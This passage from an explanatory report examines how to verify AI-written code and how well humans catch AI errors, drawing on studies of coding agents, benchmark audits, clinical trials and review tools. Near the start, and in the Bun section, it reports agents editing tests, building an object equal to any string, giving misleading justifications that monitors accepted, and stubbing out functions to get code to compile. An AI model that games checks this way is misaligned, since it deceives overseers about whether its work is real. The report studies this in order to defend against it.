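When the checks contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the test files unchanged. In one case, GPT-5 passed two checks that required different strings by creating an object that counted as equal to any string. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs such behavior and lists signs a reviewer can look for, such as code that branches on a test's sample inputs or file names.

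Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on real issues |
| Letting the agent hand the task to a person | Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Making the tests read-only | Agents could no longer edit tests, but could still write code that recognized them |
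| Hiding the tests | Cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks |

A second model was an unreliable safeguard on the larger tasks. Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short coding problems but only 42% to 65% on real software issues. In one cheat that a monitor missed, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer that setting. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to pass the test and called this backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Comparing the code with the original issue would have shown the conflict.

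These rates are for tasks that no agent could pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran similar tests on newer models. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. A company that promises to merge any change that passes its tests is telling its agents much the same thing.

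Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in a shared record, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. They had seen a method that passed the test. A company should therefore keep rejected work where reviewers, but not authoring agents, can read it.

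Evidence from real projects is less alarming. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares people's pull requests with agent-supported ones. When agents modified an existing test, they were much less likely than people to leave it with no check of the result, although they did so more often than people in an estimated 22% of repositories. The count also doesn't distinguish cheating from legitimate changes, such as moving a check into a shared function. A company can easily look for tests without checks in its own repositories, and can require a person's approval for any change to an existing test.

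### Tests that are wrong

Protecting a test from the author doesn't help if the test is wrong. A test can reject correct code or accept faulty code. OpenAI found both problems in two benchmarks that developers had used to compare coding models.

The first audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark. The true share of flawed problems in the benchmark may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

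In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so any solution that named the function something else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

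When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones, but these flaws remained.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

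The engineers first judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and read the automated analysis only afterwards, so it could not shape their first impression. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review gave it to 4.1%. Such tests are more dangerous for a company than tests that wrongly reject good code, because a rejection at least makes someone look.

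Benchmark builders took these tests from pull requests, where each test had checked one change. A company that uses its old tests to judge new code takes the same risk. The company can check a test by running it on code with a known defect, which should fail, and on two correct solutions that work differently, which should both pass.

### A million checks for the Bun port

Old tests are most useful when new code has to behave exactly like old code. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. At Anthropic's list prices, this would have cost about $165,000.

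The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version of Bun. They made about 1.39 million individual checks on one platform. At least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in the code each copy wrote, working in separate sessions without the author's reasoning. Because the writers and reviewers were all Claude, most of the independence came from the tests and the original code. Sumner merged the work once every test had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that no test was deleted or skipped. He had also personally checked that the tests were actually running.

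The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, or bugs in things that had worked before. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig runs a function call inside an assertion in every build, but the Rust command Claude used drops the call from release builds, so a feature that reloads web pages worked in debugging builds but failed in some cases for users. Another regression came from a placeholder value Claude had left in the code. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that.

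Bun's tests were developed for a Zig program, so they weren't designed to catch mistakes typical of a translation into Rust. After the merge, the team added other sources of evidence, including 11 rounds of AI security review and a program that feeds random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. The random inputs led to about 15 more pull requests.

Nineteen regressions in about a million lines is a good result, but Sumner counted them himself, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Bun was also an unusually favorable case, because the old program defined the correct behavior for almost everything the new one had to do. The retry code had no earlier version to compare against, because the payment service had never retried a payment.

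### Tests written by another agent

When no suitable test exists, a company can ask a second agent to write one from the requirement and the bank's documentation, without showing it the code. The author then can't fit the test to its own mistake. But in Ron and colleagues' study, coding agents often failed together on ambiguous parts of a specification, so the second agent may misread the requirement in the same way and write a test that confirms the error.

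A test agent may also invent the evidence it needs by using a *mock*, which is a stand-in for another part of the system, like the simulated bank. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Mocks are often useful, for example to keep a test from moving real money, but a test with a mock is informative only if the mock behaves like the part it replaces. For the retry code, someone other than the author should build the simulated bank and compare its replies with those of the bank's own test system.

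### Scenarios hidden from the author

An author that has never seen a test can't write code that recognizes it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately, then used hidden tests that combined the features as a real user would. The most capable agents passed almost all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

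Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones isn't proof of cheating, since an honest programmer can also overlook how two features interact. The cause affects how to fix the agent, but the company shouldn't release the code in either case.

Hidden tests are useful only if the answers are hidden too. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models from three developers could reproduce fixes or details of some problems from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A company's private scenarios are less likely to be in a model's training data, but an agent could still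 find them in a folder it can read.

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, relies on hidden scenarios instead of having people read code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. Agents write the code and revise it until it meets those aims.

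At first the agents took shortcuts, such as writing "return true" to pass a narrow test. McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base. A model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built "digital twins", which are working imitations of services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive. Willison saw a demonstration before the announcement (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026), which is some outside evidence that the system exists.

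The case for this approach is stronger than its rules suggest. Agents can write more code than people can read carefully. Someone reading the retry code also has to imagine the bank's reply being lost, while a scenario can make it happen. If a hidden scenario withholds the reply, it will expose the double payment, however persuasive the agent's description is. A digital twin can also imitate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

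But an average can hide a rare and serious defect. Suppose the agents simulate 10,000 payments, and the bank's reply is lost in 20 of them. If all 20 customers pay twice, satisfaction is still 99.8%. A company would need to treat some outcomes, such as a double payment, as failures however high the average is. Satisfaction also measures what ordinary users experience, whereas the main threat to access-control software is an attacker who tries things no ordinary user would.

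Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the problem of shared blind spots, since the same kind of system writes and judges the code. The digital twins of services such as Okta add to this problem. If the agents misunderstand how Okta handles an expired login, they may build the same mistake into both the product and the twin. The team could reduce this risk by regularly sending the same requests to the twin and the real service and comparing the replies.

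The Stanford article also objects that when such software fails, nobody may be able to explain the failure or say who was responsible. It points out that customers and auditors have no standard for what satisfaction score is sufficient, and that StrongDM's kind of software comes with the same legal disclaimers as software that people have reviewed. These are arguments rather than findings. Engineers can still read the code after a failure if they have kept the skill. But McCarthy gives no figures for how many defects the scenarios catch or miss, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios are a good replacement for code review.

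### Opening the original source

A reviewer can often settle a factual claim by opening the source. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked this by using two commands to search the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. He found a Bun version number that hadn't been released yet and the names of 563 Rust source files. His check didn't depend on anything Sumner had written.

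The check is weaker if the author chooses what the reviewer reads. The agent may accurately quote the bank's documentation as saying that the bank pays once per key, but leave out the next sentence, which says that the bank discards keys after a day. The reviewer should find the page independently, read the text around the quotation, and note the page's version, because the bank may change the page later. Documentation can also be wrong about the system it describes, so important claims should be tested on the bank's test system as well.

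### Proofs that a program checks

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't rely on trust in the author, so it is still independent when a model writes the proof. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program has a certain property.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. For a corrected version of the retry code, an agent might prove that every attempt at one payment carries the same key. Even if the proof is correct, a customer could still pay twice if the service retries after the bank has discarded the key. The reviewer can skip the steps of the proof but has to check that the theorem matches the requirement and that its assumptions about the bank are true.

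A compiler such as Rust's does a more limited check of the same kind. It rejects ordinary Rust code that contains any of several common memory errors, including using memory after the program has released it. But about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't check everything, often because the code calls a library in another language. One of Claude's reviewers found such a memory error in code that had compiled. An author can also get code to compile without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that caused errors with empty placeholders until he changed the instructions.

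### Song's audit of the experiment's own records

Tests and proofs provide evidence about the work, but a third party may also need to know whether the review took place as described. That can be hard to establish afterward, as Song's comparison of reviewers shows. Song audited the records of all 900 review sessions before the final analysis.

The 540 records from GPT and Gemini models included the name of the requested model, the length of the call and a timestamp for each session. The 360 records from Claude were much less informative because Song had run those reviews through Claude Code, and the coordinating session had copied the results into files without keeping the reviewers' original output. In several runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp.

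In one run, 92% of the defect descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The session in charge may have pasted genuine findings into the script, or it may have edited the findings or written them itself. Song couldn't tell which without the original output, and so excluded the run. Song describes the remaining Claude records as unverified rather than clean.

The audit also found 14 calls to other models that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. The analysis had counted these failed calls as reviews that found no defects. In a company, the same mistake would let a change through because the model reviewing it had crashed.

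Claude Code also helped with the audit by checking the manuscript against the raw data. A checker related to the author could still find these problems because it had the files to compare.

Digital signatures would have solved only part of this. A signature is a code computed from a file and a secret key, and it lets anyone confirm that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. If the session in charge had signed its files, the signatures would have proved that it wrote them, which nobody doubted. For a signature to be useful, the system that receives the reviewer's output has to sign it before any other model can edit it. Similarly, a signature made with an engineer's key doesn't prove that she approved a change if her agent can use the same key.

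### The minimum record of a review

The gaps in Song's records suggest what a company should keep for every review. Most of it can be saved automatically.

| Item | Record for the retry code | What was missing in Song's records |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The exact version of the code, and the model and tool that reviewed it | Confirmation that the provider ran the model requested |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including those the tool adds | The prompts that the Claude reviewers actually received |
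| Inputs seen | The files the reviewer could open, and the version of the bank's documentation | The folder that GPT-5.4 could read |
| Raw findings | The reviewer's unedited output, its time, and whether the call finished | The original output of all 360 Claude reviews |
| Disposition | For each finding, whether someone fixed or rejected it, who decided and why | A check by hand of which findings were real defects |
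| Approver | The person who approved the change, and the version she approved | Not applicable, since the experiment released nothing |

Of these items, companies are most likely to skip the disposition, because someone has to write it. Suppose the reviewer reports the double payment and the agent replies that unique keys prevent it. If the record shows only that the finding is closed, a later reader can't tell whether an engineer checked the bank's documentation or the agent dismissed the objection. One sentence naming who closed the finding and linking to the evidence is enough.

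The approver's entry has to refer to an exact version of the code because an agent can keep working after a review. If the agent changes one line after the engineer approves the pull request, her approval no longer covers the code the company is about to release, and the system should require her to approve it again.

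## Trials with people: whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

The engineer's approval is worth little if she would also have approved a faulty version. Most experiments on whether people notice a model's mistakes come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer independently.

These experiments measure how often a person is right with an AI's help, and how often the person rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong, which is the human reviewer's catch rate. An accurate AI can make people right more often while lowering their catch rate, so a trial can show that doctors do better with AI without showing that they are good at checking it.

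### Automation bias when the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment from 2023 in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how strongly an image suggests cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

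| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop includes any help that the correct suggestions gave, so it overstates the harm from the wrong ones. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later images, and radiologists might behave differently with a product that is rarely wrong.

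Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without AI. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune to this bias, and it did affect the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

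Language models can also give reasons for an answer, which might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations from earlier AI systems made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomized trial of faulty advice from a language model. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were free of errors for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and that physicians in the group with faulty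 advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training did not prevent this harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors change their minds. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources, and could revise their own. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

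When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). So the physicians did not simply defer to CORA, but they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where a reviewer is most needed.

The physicians rated whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, regardless of whether they agreed with the answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support in its sources, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the level of support at random, so part of this difference may come from harder questions, on which physicians are both less sure and more easily persuaded. Even so, CORA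 chose the sources as well as the answer, so a physician who read only those sources had no evidence from outside the system.

Many errors that look like automation bias would have happened without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. With AI, the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of the 120, a miss rate of 78%. Their diagnosis without AI was also wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12.

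Most of the misses were therefore correlated errors on cases that were hard for both the pathologists and the AI, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. A warning about automation bias would do little in these cases, because the pathologists had not reached the right diagnosis without the AI either. But the pathologists can have been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the AI led them to abandon a right diagnosis in at least 31% of the cases where they had one. This is close to the 35% in Chanda and colleagues' study.

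Some evidence from ordinary practice suggests that doctors don't just copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell their clinical notes from those of doctors without it, but this doesn't show how often the doctors noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

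A company could ask the engineer to write down her own judgment before she reads the model's report. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw a customized GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then consulted the model and could revise their answers.

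| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | About 90% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, but this difference was not significant. Without the six participants who departed from the instructions, the difference was significant, at 92 seconds or about 15%.

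Human-first review took up to a minute and a half longer per case and did not improve scores. But Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored higher than the physicians, so being drawn toward its answers would usually help.

A reviewer who checks nothing can even have a higher average score than one who checks. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor alone is right in 75, and their errors are independent. A doctor who always adopts the AI's answer is right in 90 cases and catches none of the AI's ten errors. A doctor who switches to the AI's answer as often as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study is right in about 87, but keeps the right answer in about five of the ten cases where the AI is wrong.

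The hospital can do better than either if it compares the doctor's answer with the AI's before anyone revises. Exactly one of the two would be right in about 30 of the 100 cases, and these would include seven or eight of the AI's ten errors. A third person could decide these cases, which would mean about four referrals for each AI error exposed. If the doctor and the AI find the same cases hard, as in the pathology trial, the comparison will expose fewer errors. It also works only if the AI hasn't influenced the doctor's first answer.

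The order of work also affects the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyze each case independently, but in the physician-first group it received the physician's answers along with the case. In the 29 cases they examined from each group, the model's own list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would have been relying on her own opinion repeated back to her. Sending the case to the model in a separate session, without her answers, would have kept them from influencing its list.

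People who have already made a judgment may revise it without looking at the evidence again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A company that asks for a reason whenever someone changes a judgment could tell which changes came from new evidence and which came from trust in the AI.

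### A person working with a model critic

The engineer can use a second model to look for faults instead of comparing her judgment with the author model's. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes comments on code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers trained it mainly on ChatGPT answers into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. They then compared its reviews with those of contractors, who could run the code and had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

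CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the model's review to a person's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their shorter reviews. They then cite gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

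In the team condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already in the form and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews covered the serious problems much better than reviews by contractors working alone, but no better than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so CriticGPT found most of the problems and the contractors mainly removed false alarms.

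Starting from the model's comments may have contributed to this. A contractor who first wrote an independent review might have found problems that CriticGPT missed, but the study didn't test that order.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures show that CriticGPT could direct people to answers worth a second look. They don't show that it made people four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

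The code in the study was short and usually in a single file, whereas agents today change multiple files. The bugs that contractors planted also differed from those that models make. Since OpenAI built both the critic and ChatGPT, the results provide little evidence about whether an unrelated critic would have helped more.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial from June 2026 in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases. The design partly resembled that of the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but here both groups could see faulty advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice, averaged from three models of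 different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The average gain also doesn't show what happens when all three models approve a wrong answer. A green light could then persuade a physician just as CORA's citations did.

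### Breast screening with one reader or two

The best-tested redesign of a human double check is in breast screening. In European programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also flagged about the riskiest 1% of examinations,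 and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program's marks on suspicious parts of the image stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to show them, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading. When the software failed to analyze an examination, it received the standard double reading.

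*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with those from the earlier report on detection and workload.

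| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

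Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. The group also had a lower rate of interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did meet its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20% in that rate.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may help, and most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, although the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded nearby tissue.

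Triage reduced the work because more than nine in ten examinations no longer needed a second radiologist. The extra cancers detected must be due largely to the information the AI gave the radiologist, not to two people reading independently, since most women in the AI-supported group had only one reader. The trial did not test the scores, the marks and single reading separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

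The AI scored each image before the radiologist read it, so its judgment was independent of hers, but hers was not independent of its score. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. They were deliberately using the same influence that misled readers in Dratsch's experiment. The AI was useful enough for this influence to help on average, but a cancer with a low score would be read by only one radiologist, who would have been told that the risk was low.

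That situation is not rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 45% of interval cancers in the Norwegian screening program. The other 55% would have had a single reader. But if only about a tenth of all examinations get a 10, Transpara still picked out cancers that screening had missed far more often than chance would. This suggests that the AI and radiologists have partly different weaknesses.

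Other trials have kept the radiologists' judgment independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a threshold, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than conventional reading. This design doesn't reduce the radiologists' initial reading work, but an AI error can't sway them before they give their own opinions.

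Hernström and colleagues also cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI combined with a single radiologist's reading found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information as they read. Independence may therefore not always find the most cancers, but the comparison is weak because these were separate studies.

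A company could use similar triage, assigning one reviewer to routine changes and two reviewers to changes that move money. But in MASAI the AI reviewed images it had no part in producing. If the agent that wrote the retry code also rated its risk, its mistake about unique keys would probably lead it to rate the change as safe. MASAI could also check its decisions against diagnoses over two years. A company that doesn't track later failures won't know whether its low-risk category is really low-risk.

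### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse might read the prescription, calculate the dose and only then compare it with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says the dose is 5 milligrams and the second confirms it. Both nurses sign in either case, so the record doesn't show whether the second one calculated the dose.

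It is still unclear how much double-checking helps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that checking by two people leads to fewer errors than checking by one. Most of the studies in the review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it, so their results may reflect the effect of a second signature more than that of a second independent check. In the antimicrobial study itself, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but patients whose prescriptions got a second check may have differed in other ways.

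Staff may also skip much of a double check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared an opioid in a room with deliberate hazards. The median participant performed one of the double check's seven steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. Fewer than 30% performed each of the other steps. Physicians did not do significantly better than nurses.

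According to the nursing review, the main obstacles include frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. If a hospital responds only by requiring another signature, all of these obstacles remain. An engineer who reads the agent's description of the retry code, sees that the tests passed and clicks "approve" has also done a primed check.

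### Conditions for an informative human check

To add information, the engineer needs evidence the agent did not select. Before opening the pull request, she could read the requirement and the bank's documentation and write down what should happen if a reply gets lost. It would be enough to write that the second attempt must carry the same key. She could then compare the code with what she wrote before reading the agent's explanation or the second model's report.

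She also needs time. At the contractors' pace of 50 minutes per review, an engineer who did nothing else could review about nine short pieces of code in an eight-hour day, and agents can produce code for review faster than that. When they do, the company has to limit the number of changes, make them smaller or decide which ones can do without a careful human reading. If it gave her 30 changes a day, most of them would get a primed check.

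Reviewers need knowledge of the specific work they are checking. OpenAI's contractors had years of Python experience but still lacked knowledge they needed about some libraries. An engineer who doesn't know how the bank treats repeated requests may be unable to judge the retry code, and she should be able to pass the change to someone who knows. General AI training is a poor substitute for this knowledge, since physicians with 20 hours of it still did worse with faulty advice.

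Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, whether or not any law requires human oversight. Radiologists in the MASAI trial could overrule the AI and often did. They were told to recall all women whose examinations the AI had flagged as extra-high risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. An engineer who must justify every refusal to her manager, but never an approval, has a strong reason to approve. A reviewer who never refuses may be getting good work, so her refusal rate alone can't show whether she is checking it.

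The company can measure how often the engineer catches defects by planting known ones in some changes and blocking the release of those changes whatever she decides. Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. Of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, only 48 had a physician who was right and an AI that was wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for how often physicians kept the right answer ran from 51% to 78%. About 50 planted defects would give a similarly rough estimate of the engineer's catch rate. Some should come with a persuasive explanation and a passed test, because the real defects she has to catch will too.

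## Working systems: second-model review and approval rules in use

An engineer who needs most of an hour to review a change carefully can't keep up with several agents, so many companies now have a model read each change first. GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI have described how they use models as reviewers. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, most of which also sell the tools. None of the accounts includes the share of known defects that the model caught.

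### GitHub's Rubber Duck

GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent that engineers run from a command line. In April 2026, GitHub added Rubber Duck, a critic that reviews the agent's work using a model from a different family. At first, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. In May, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions that use GPT, and made GPT-5.5 available as the critic for Claude.

The agent can request a critique after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, after writing tests but before running them, or when it is stuck. The user can request one at any time. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the code but not change it. It separates problems that would make the work fail from less serious ones, and ignores style.

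GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone. It scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on difficult problems, which span at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

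GitHub didn't publish the scores behind the 74.7%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If Sonnet solved 40% of the tasks and Opus 44%, closing 74.7% of the gap would mean solving about three more tasks in 100. GitHub also doesn't say whether the 3.8% is in percentage points or a relative increase, and it gives no confidence intervals.

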